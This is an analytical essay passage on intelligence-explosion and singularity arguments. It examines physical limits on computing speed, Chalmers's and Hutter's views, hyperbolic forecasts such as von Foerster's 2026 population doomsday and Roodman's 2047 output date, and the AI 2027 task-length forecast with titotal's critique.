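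Signal delays limit even a machine as small as Lloyd's ultimate laptop. Each of its 10^31 bits could flip about 10^19 times a second, or billions of times while a signal crosses the machine. It would therefore be much better at doing many things at once than at doing one thing after another. To make it more serial, its builders would have to compress it. At the extreme, it would become a black hole about 10^−27 metres in radius, and a signal would travel around its edge in roughly the time a bit takes to flip. Lloyd estimated that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, and he left open whether anyone could program one even in principle.

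### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Processor speeds stopped doubling every two years long before engineers reached any of these limits. In 1996 Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at about 200 million cycles a second. By late 2004 they reached 3.8 billion, after doubling roughly every two years. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at about 6 billion. If the earlier pace had continued, they would have reached nearly 4 trillion.

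The cause was heat, but far more of it than Landauer's minimum. The power a chip spends on switching is roughly proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance of its circuits, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so they could raise the frequency without making the chip much hotter. By the mid-2000s, they could not lower the voltage much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. A higher frequency then meant more heat than a normal cooling system could remove.

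Better materials or a different kind of switch could move this barrier. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 10^15 operations a second uses 10^−12 joules for each, about 350 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Clock speed has less room to grow. At 6 billion cycles a second, light travels only five centimetres per cycle, so a signal needs at least two cycles to cross a ten-centimetre machine.

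Since then, most of the gains have come from chips that do more things at once. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting speedup. If a fraction p of a program's work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, N processors make the program

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast. With p at 95 percent, a thousand processors make it 19.6 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. A designer who ran on such a program would get a little over four doublings from parallel hardware. After that, chips could keep doubling in power while the designer's thoughts came hardly any faster.

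A program that imitates a brain would do much better. With a processor for every neuron, it might approach the limit set by signal delay without a rise in clock speed, but adding more processors after that would not make it faster. The doubling argument could therefore still hold after clock speeds stop rising, but it would depend on a program of this kind.

### A simple resistive term

In Hanson's 1998 collection of comments on Vinge, the physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford made a general objection to infinities. "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term," he wrote, and he added that such terms always exist. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to race ahead of the rest of humanity. Those who succeeded would still have to obey the laws of physics and could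 not fly faster than light.

As mathematics, the remark is true only if the resistance grows fast enough. In the continuous version of the 1996 argument, the designers' speed s grows at the rate ks² and becomes infinite after 2.9 years. Suppose that some kind of friction takes away an amount proportional to speed:

ds/dt = ks² − rs

If r is half of k, speed at first grows only half as fast, but it still becomes infinite, after four years instead of 2.9. The loss matters less and less as s increases, because s² grows faster than s. To prevent the infinity, the resistance has to catch up with s². It does so in this equation, where L is a maximum speed:

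ds/dt = ks²(1 − s/L)

Here the resistive term is ks³/L, and s levels off at L. If L is a million times human speed, the designers reach half that speed after 2.9 years, about 20 minutes later than they would without a limit. A resistive term of this kind therefore removes the infinity but may leave nearly all the earlier growth unchanged.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also contributed to the collection, questioned Benford's main point. He asked what would happen if a superintelligence could get around all the resistive terms, and pointed out that an interruption might be only temporary. Vinge replied to Benford that some apparent barriers might turn out to be misconceptions. Nielsen's objection applies to glitches and power failures, which better engineering can reduce, but not to the speed of light or the energy in a kilogram of matter. Those limits are so high, however, that Benford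 could not use them to show that growth would stop anywhere near the human level.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave up the claim that computing power would become infinite but defended most of the rest of the argument. His 2010 paper treated speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so a machine that only runs faster does not count as more intelligent. A speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the other way round, but he thought the two ideas worked particularly well together. Suppose a machine somewhat more intelligent than people needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and each successor can do the same. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level.

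In this scenario, speed grows far more than intelligence. After twenty generations, the machines think about a million times as fast as the first one but are only 6.7 times as intelligent. If signal delay stopped the gains in speed after 24 generations, each later generation would still arrive about four seconds after the last, and intelligence would more than quadruple every minute. A limit on speed would therefore slow the growth of intelligence to an exponential rate, but only a separate limit on intelligence, or on how quickly machines can produce their successors, could stop it.

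Chalmers acknowledged that no such process could go on forever if the accepted laws of physics are correct, or even if energy is merely finite. But he argued that both quantities might still be "pushed to the limits of what is physically possible", and that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near those limits. He considered the result similar enough to a mathematical singularity for the name to be reasonable, though it would not strictly be one. The rest of the paper uses the word for an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

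His case is strong for speed, since even the lowest limit in the table is millions of times human speed. Nobody can draw up a similar table for intelligence, because it has no agreed unit and no known maximum. Chalmers argued more generally that it would be surprising if evolution, which produced human intelligence only recently, had already come close to an upper bound.

He considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle to self-improvement itself. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then increase intelligence by just 21 percent in total. Such gains don't meet Ord's condition that they add up to an infinite amount.

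The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised the same possibility in a later symposium on the paper. Chalmers replied that in his argument a machine is the next generation only if it exceeds its predecessor by at least a fixed amount, so shrinking gains don't make the argument invalid. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep making gains of that size.

Chalmers observed that fairly small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also had training and colleagues that most people lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability.

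Chalmers also made a much weaker claim, that even if returns diminish, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. This is close to Yudkowsky's minimal case, and it is compatible with the physical limits. Machines 21 percent more intelligent than people and a million times as fast would be well below every limit in the table.

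His formal argument does not rely on the four-year schedule either. It allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, then decades for machines more intelligent than any human, and decades more for machines far beyond that. He noted that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of resources such as energy, but he expected the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of machines. He thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build the next generation.

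Chalmers gave up the idea of reaching infinity with some regret. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, he recalled first coming across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, along with the idea of a combined intelligence and speed explosion. He was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge to a single point, and took this to be essential to the concept. He was "a little disappointed" that later discussions had moved away from it.

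### Who would notice a speed explosion?

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who contributed to that symposium, doubted that speed alone would make much difference. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), he imagined a society of minds living in a simulated world. If its operators used additional computing power to speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could look outside, where everything would seem to slow down. If computing power grew hyperbolically, their infinite subjective future would fit into a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would seem to come to a halt. Hutter compared this to the reverse of falling into a black hole, where an astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by their own clock but a distant observer never sees them cross the edge.

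Outsiders would see the minds speed up until they became impossible to follow, and in the extreme case might "witness only noise". Hutter concluded that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

Unlike Hutter's simulated society, Yudkowsky's designers make real chips, so their surroundings do not speed up with them. Hutter also considered a mind that speeds up while its environment does not. It has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But it gets less new information per subjective hour, and there may be a limit to how much it can conclude from a small amount. A designer waiting for a test result could analyse earlier results, but would eventually learn little more from them.

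Hutter also pointed out that an infinity in intelligence may depend on the choice of scale. He imagined a chess program whose skill rises steadily and equals t at time t, with perfect play counting as 1. If someone measures its skill as 1/(1 − t) instead, the skill becomes infinite at t = 1, although the program plays the same games. In his own theory, intelligence is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects average performance over all possible tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. He did not know how far people are below the upper bound of 1.

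Hutter suggested that if people are not too far below that bound, outsiders could record the fast minds' activity and replay it in slow motion to understand it. The same would be true of designers who only became faster, as in the 1996 argument, since a person could have had each of their thoughts. But people would fall behind very quickly. When the designers run 15 million times as fast as people, replaying one second of their work at human speed takes almost six months.

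## Can a curve that reaches infinity give a date?

A hyperbola fitted to past data gives a date because the curve reaches infinity on a particular day. In the best-known example, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in *Science* in 1960 that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. About a month before that date, the population was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

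### World population and November 13, 2026

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They assumed that a larger population grows by a higher percentage each year. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but people can communicate and cooperate, so larger numbers may improve their living conditions. The formula that best fitted the estimates was

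N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, the population almost exactly doubles each time the period left before the infinity halves. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's schedule. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

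The next table compares the formula with the actual population. Most of the population figures come from Hart (2026), in *News just in*.

| Date | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1805 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8 |
| October 2026 | About 2,000 | 8.3 |

For about three decades after 1960, the population was slightly ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. In an interview for Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern said the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

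The growth rate had stopped following the formula much earlier. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of the slowdown to about 1963, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the peak at 2.1 percent a year in 1968. Under the formula, growth would have reached 2.1 percent only in about 1980 and risen to 3 percent by 1994. Because the population had grown faster than the formula predicted during the 1960s, someone who checked only the total could have missed the slowdown for another twenty-five years and believed that the formula still worked.

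Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, while annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The population took 48 years to grow from two billion to four, and another 48 to reach eight. Growth over those two doublings was therefore exponential on average, and it is now slowing further.

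The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families. The equation did not, but the rest of the paper called for cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster never expected the doomsday and meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to limit population growth before the planet's finite resources did so. The paper's subtitle also made the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Nobody could use the formula to date anything without knowing whether that condition would hold, which the formula could not show.

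Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date as 2026.87 plus or minus 5.5 years. Cohen explained the exact day, November 13, as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The 5.5-year margin measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the curve if the formula is right. It does not account for the possibility that people will change their behaviour and the formula will stop applying.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also argued that such forecasts had become more accurate over time. Using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's group expected their own error to be about ten years. But they measured the earlier errors against their own predicted date, which was still in the future. The forecasts converged because later data stayed near the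 same curve, which doesn't show that the data will stay near it until the predicted date.

*The singularity as a phase transition (extended abstract)* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) argues that a hyperbolic trend should be taken seriously as a sign that the trend cannot last, and that something must change how the system behaves before the curve reaches infinity. Solomonoff had similarly warned that his own equations would stop being valid as the infinity approached. On this reading, if the fitted curve is accurate, the date it gives is the latest at which growth could leave the curve. Population growth left its fitted curve about sixty years before that date.

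### World output and 2047

David Roodman, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, studied the value of the world's annual output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The world economy has tended to double faster as it has grown, so a curve that reaches infinity fits its history well. Roodman added random shocks to the curve to represent events such as plagues and wars, partly because he hoped this would make an infinity possible but not inevitable.

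Roodman's model, starting from the world economy of 2019, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. It puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at 1 in 10^69. Before output became infinite, the economy would have to grow at rates that no large country has ever sustained. The model gives about an even chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

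Like von Foerster's 5.5 years, these figures assume that the model has the right form. Roodman tested this by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and comparing the next observation with thousands of simulated continuations. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, so the model underestimated the industrial revolution. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The long record also fixes the timing only loosely, since starting the simulations in 10,000 BCE instead of 2019 gives a median date of 1527 for the infinity.

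Smaller families may explain part of the recent shortfall, because they weakened the feedback between population and invention in Michael Kremer's model. In a model where ideas become harder to find, growth can keep accelerating if the number of people producing ideas rises fast enough. That rise became much harder to achieve once societies stopped having more children as they got richer. AI could restore the feedback, because a richer economy could buy more artificial researchers. But data from before such researchers existed can't show when they will arrive.

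Roodman took the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the economy is unstable and might rise or fall sharply, not as a date when output would actually become infinite. He noted that his equations treat innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world at once, while real inventions take time to adopt, and these delays prevent an infinity. In another version of the model, where a growing economy uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses. If the long-term pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

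Roodman's reading is more defensible than the literal one, but it removes most of the date's meaning. If the same feedback can lead to a boom or a collapse, we cannot use 2047 to predict which will happen, or when, if delays matter. Roodman quotes the economist Robert Solow's joke about such models, that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually pass any bound and another to say it will do so "before Christmas".

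### The dates in "Staring into the Singularity"

Von Foerster and Roodman fitted their curves to population and world output, which had already been accelerating for centuries. Yudkowsky had no data for the accelerating part of his curve, because in the doubling argument the intervals begin to shrink only at human equivalence. To get a date for infinite computing power, he had to extend ordinary exponential growth to human equivalence and then add three or four years.

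His 2021 date is therefore for hardware matching the brain, his 2035 date is for human equivalence in an older projection, and his 2025 date is for the Singularity itself. All three depend on how much computing power a mind needs. An estimate ten times too low adds 3.3 doublings, and one a thousand times too low adds ten. The table applies an eighteen-month doubling time to the 2021 date and a two-year doubling time to the 2035 date, as Yudkowsky did.

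| Computing power needed, compared with the estimate | Extra doublings | Instead of 2021 | Instead of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth | −10 | 2006 | 2015 |
| A tenth | −3.3 | 2016 | 2028 |
| Ten times | 3.3 | 2026 | 2042 |
| A thousand times | 10 | 2036 | 2055 |

A thousandfold error is realistic, since Yudkowsky's estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times Moravec's 1998 estimate. With that much uncertainty, the process could start at any time within a span of thirty or forty years, while the shrinking intervals that follow last only three or four years in total. Almost all the uncertainty in the date of the infinity therefore comes from the start date, which doesn't depend on the hyperbola.

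The hardware forecast was fairly good. Yudkowsky's starting figure for 1996 was about the speed of that year's fastest supercomputer. In 2018 IBM's Summit supercomputer passed his figure for the brain, 10^17 operations a second, three years earlier than his calculation implied. But no computer program could do a chip designer's whole job in 2018 or 2021, so the doublings he expected to follow did not begin.

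By late 2026, AI agents were doing part of the research at AI companies, and chip designers had been using AI tools for years. But people still ran the chip industry, and new manufacturing processes still came two to three years apart. The 2025 date for the Singularity had passed, and the 2035 date for human equivalence was nine years away. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) objected to using hardware to predict when AI will arrive. The record supports his objection, since the hardware was available on time but the programs were not.

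Yudkowsky also named some dates as goals. He once wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He would have liked it to happen in 2005, and thought he had a reasonable chance of doing this through AI with $100 million a year. The Singularity Institute hoped to finish by about 2008. Neither year came from a curve, so the missed dates are evidence about his estimate of how hard AI would be to build, not about the doubling argument.

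The failure of the 2025 date doesn't refute the argument. The argument can be right about what happens after computers reach human equivalence even if it can't be used to predict when they will reach it.

Nagy and colleagues found that doubling times for information technology had already shortened. They examined six long-term trends in storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. In all six, progress was faster than exponential, and a hyperbola often fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential. A forecaster could get a date from such a fit, but the date would have the same weakness as von Foerster's. The fit would also describe technology designed by people rather than machines.

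### AI 2027 and a ratio of 0.9

Even if human equivalence has arrived and each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, the total time still depends heavily on that fraction. Yudkowsky used 0.5. One version of a 2025 forecast behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, used 0.9.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurković based that forecast on the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and faster towards the end. Lifland and Jurković used the trend to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version of the forecast keeps the doubling time constant, while another assumes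 that each doubling takes about 10 percent less time than the last.

If the first doubling takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take

T/(1 − r)

If each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a ratio of 0.5), the curve reaches infinity in twice the first doubling time. With a ratio of 0.9, it takes ten times the first doubling time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes five months.

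| Ratio (r) | Length of the sixth doubling | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 days | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 2 years 1 month |
| 0.9 | 3.0 months | 4 years 2 months |
| 0.95 | 3.9 months | 8 years 4 months |
| 0.99 | 4.8 months | 42 years |
| 1 | 5 months | Never |

The sixth doubling takes about a month longer at a ratio of 0.95 than at 0.9. That difference would be hard to detect in measurements that depend on which tasks the testers chose and which AI models companies happened to release, yet the higher ratio doubles the time until the length becomes infinite. At 0.99, the sixth doubling is only about a week shorter than the first, so the acceleration would be almost invisible, but the length would still become infinite within a working lifetime.

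In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model. Titotal objected that the 10 percent was assumed rather than fitted, and that it forces the task length to infinity within a few years regardless of the data. When titotal ran the model backwards, it reproduced the past poorly. Its forecasts also barely depended on how capable AI was at the start, which is strange for a model meant to extrapolate from current ability.

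Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks, the first doubling takes five months, and the goal is a task that takes a person a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, AI reaches the goal in 27 months. If it started with one-second tasks, it would be 3,600 times further from the goal but would need only 43 months. The wait can't exceed 50 months from any starting point, because the length of task AI can do is infinite by then. With a constant doubling time, starting with one-second tasks instead of one-hour tasks would lengthen the wait from about three years to eight.

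Lifland acknowledged that titotal had found real mistakes and he corrected them, but he defended the idea that doublings would get faster. He argued that AI may need to learn fewer new skills to go from month-long to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. He also argued that an AI that can do everything people can, however long the task, has no maximum task length. If such an AI ever exists, the measured length must become infinite at a definite date, which no exponential curve does.

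That second reason is sound, and Yudkowsky's curve differs on this point. Infinite computing power would need unlimited matter and energy, but an infinite task length only means that AI no longer does worse than people as tasks get longer. The second reason is still only a reason to expect the doubling time to shrink at some point. It doesn't show whether shrinking has begun or whether the ratio is 0.9 or 0.99, so it doesn't answer titotal's objection to the dates.

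The AI Futures Project replaced this approach with a more detailed model in December 2025. In the new model, task length depends on computing power and the efficiency of algorithms rather than directly on the date. Each doubling of task length can still need a smaller improvement than the one before. But the time that improvement takes depends on how quickly companies add chips and researchers, how much AI already speeds up their work, how much harder new ideas become to find, and whether experiments have enough computing power. A forecaster who expects companies to build data centres more slowly gets a later date, even with the same assumption about shrinking doublings.
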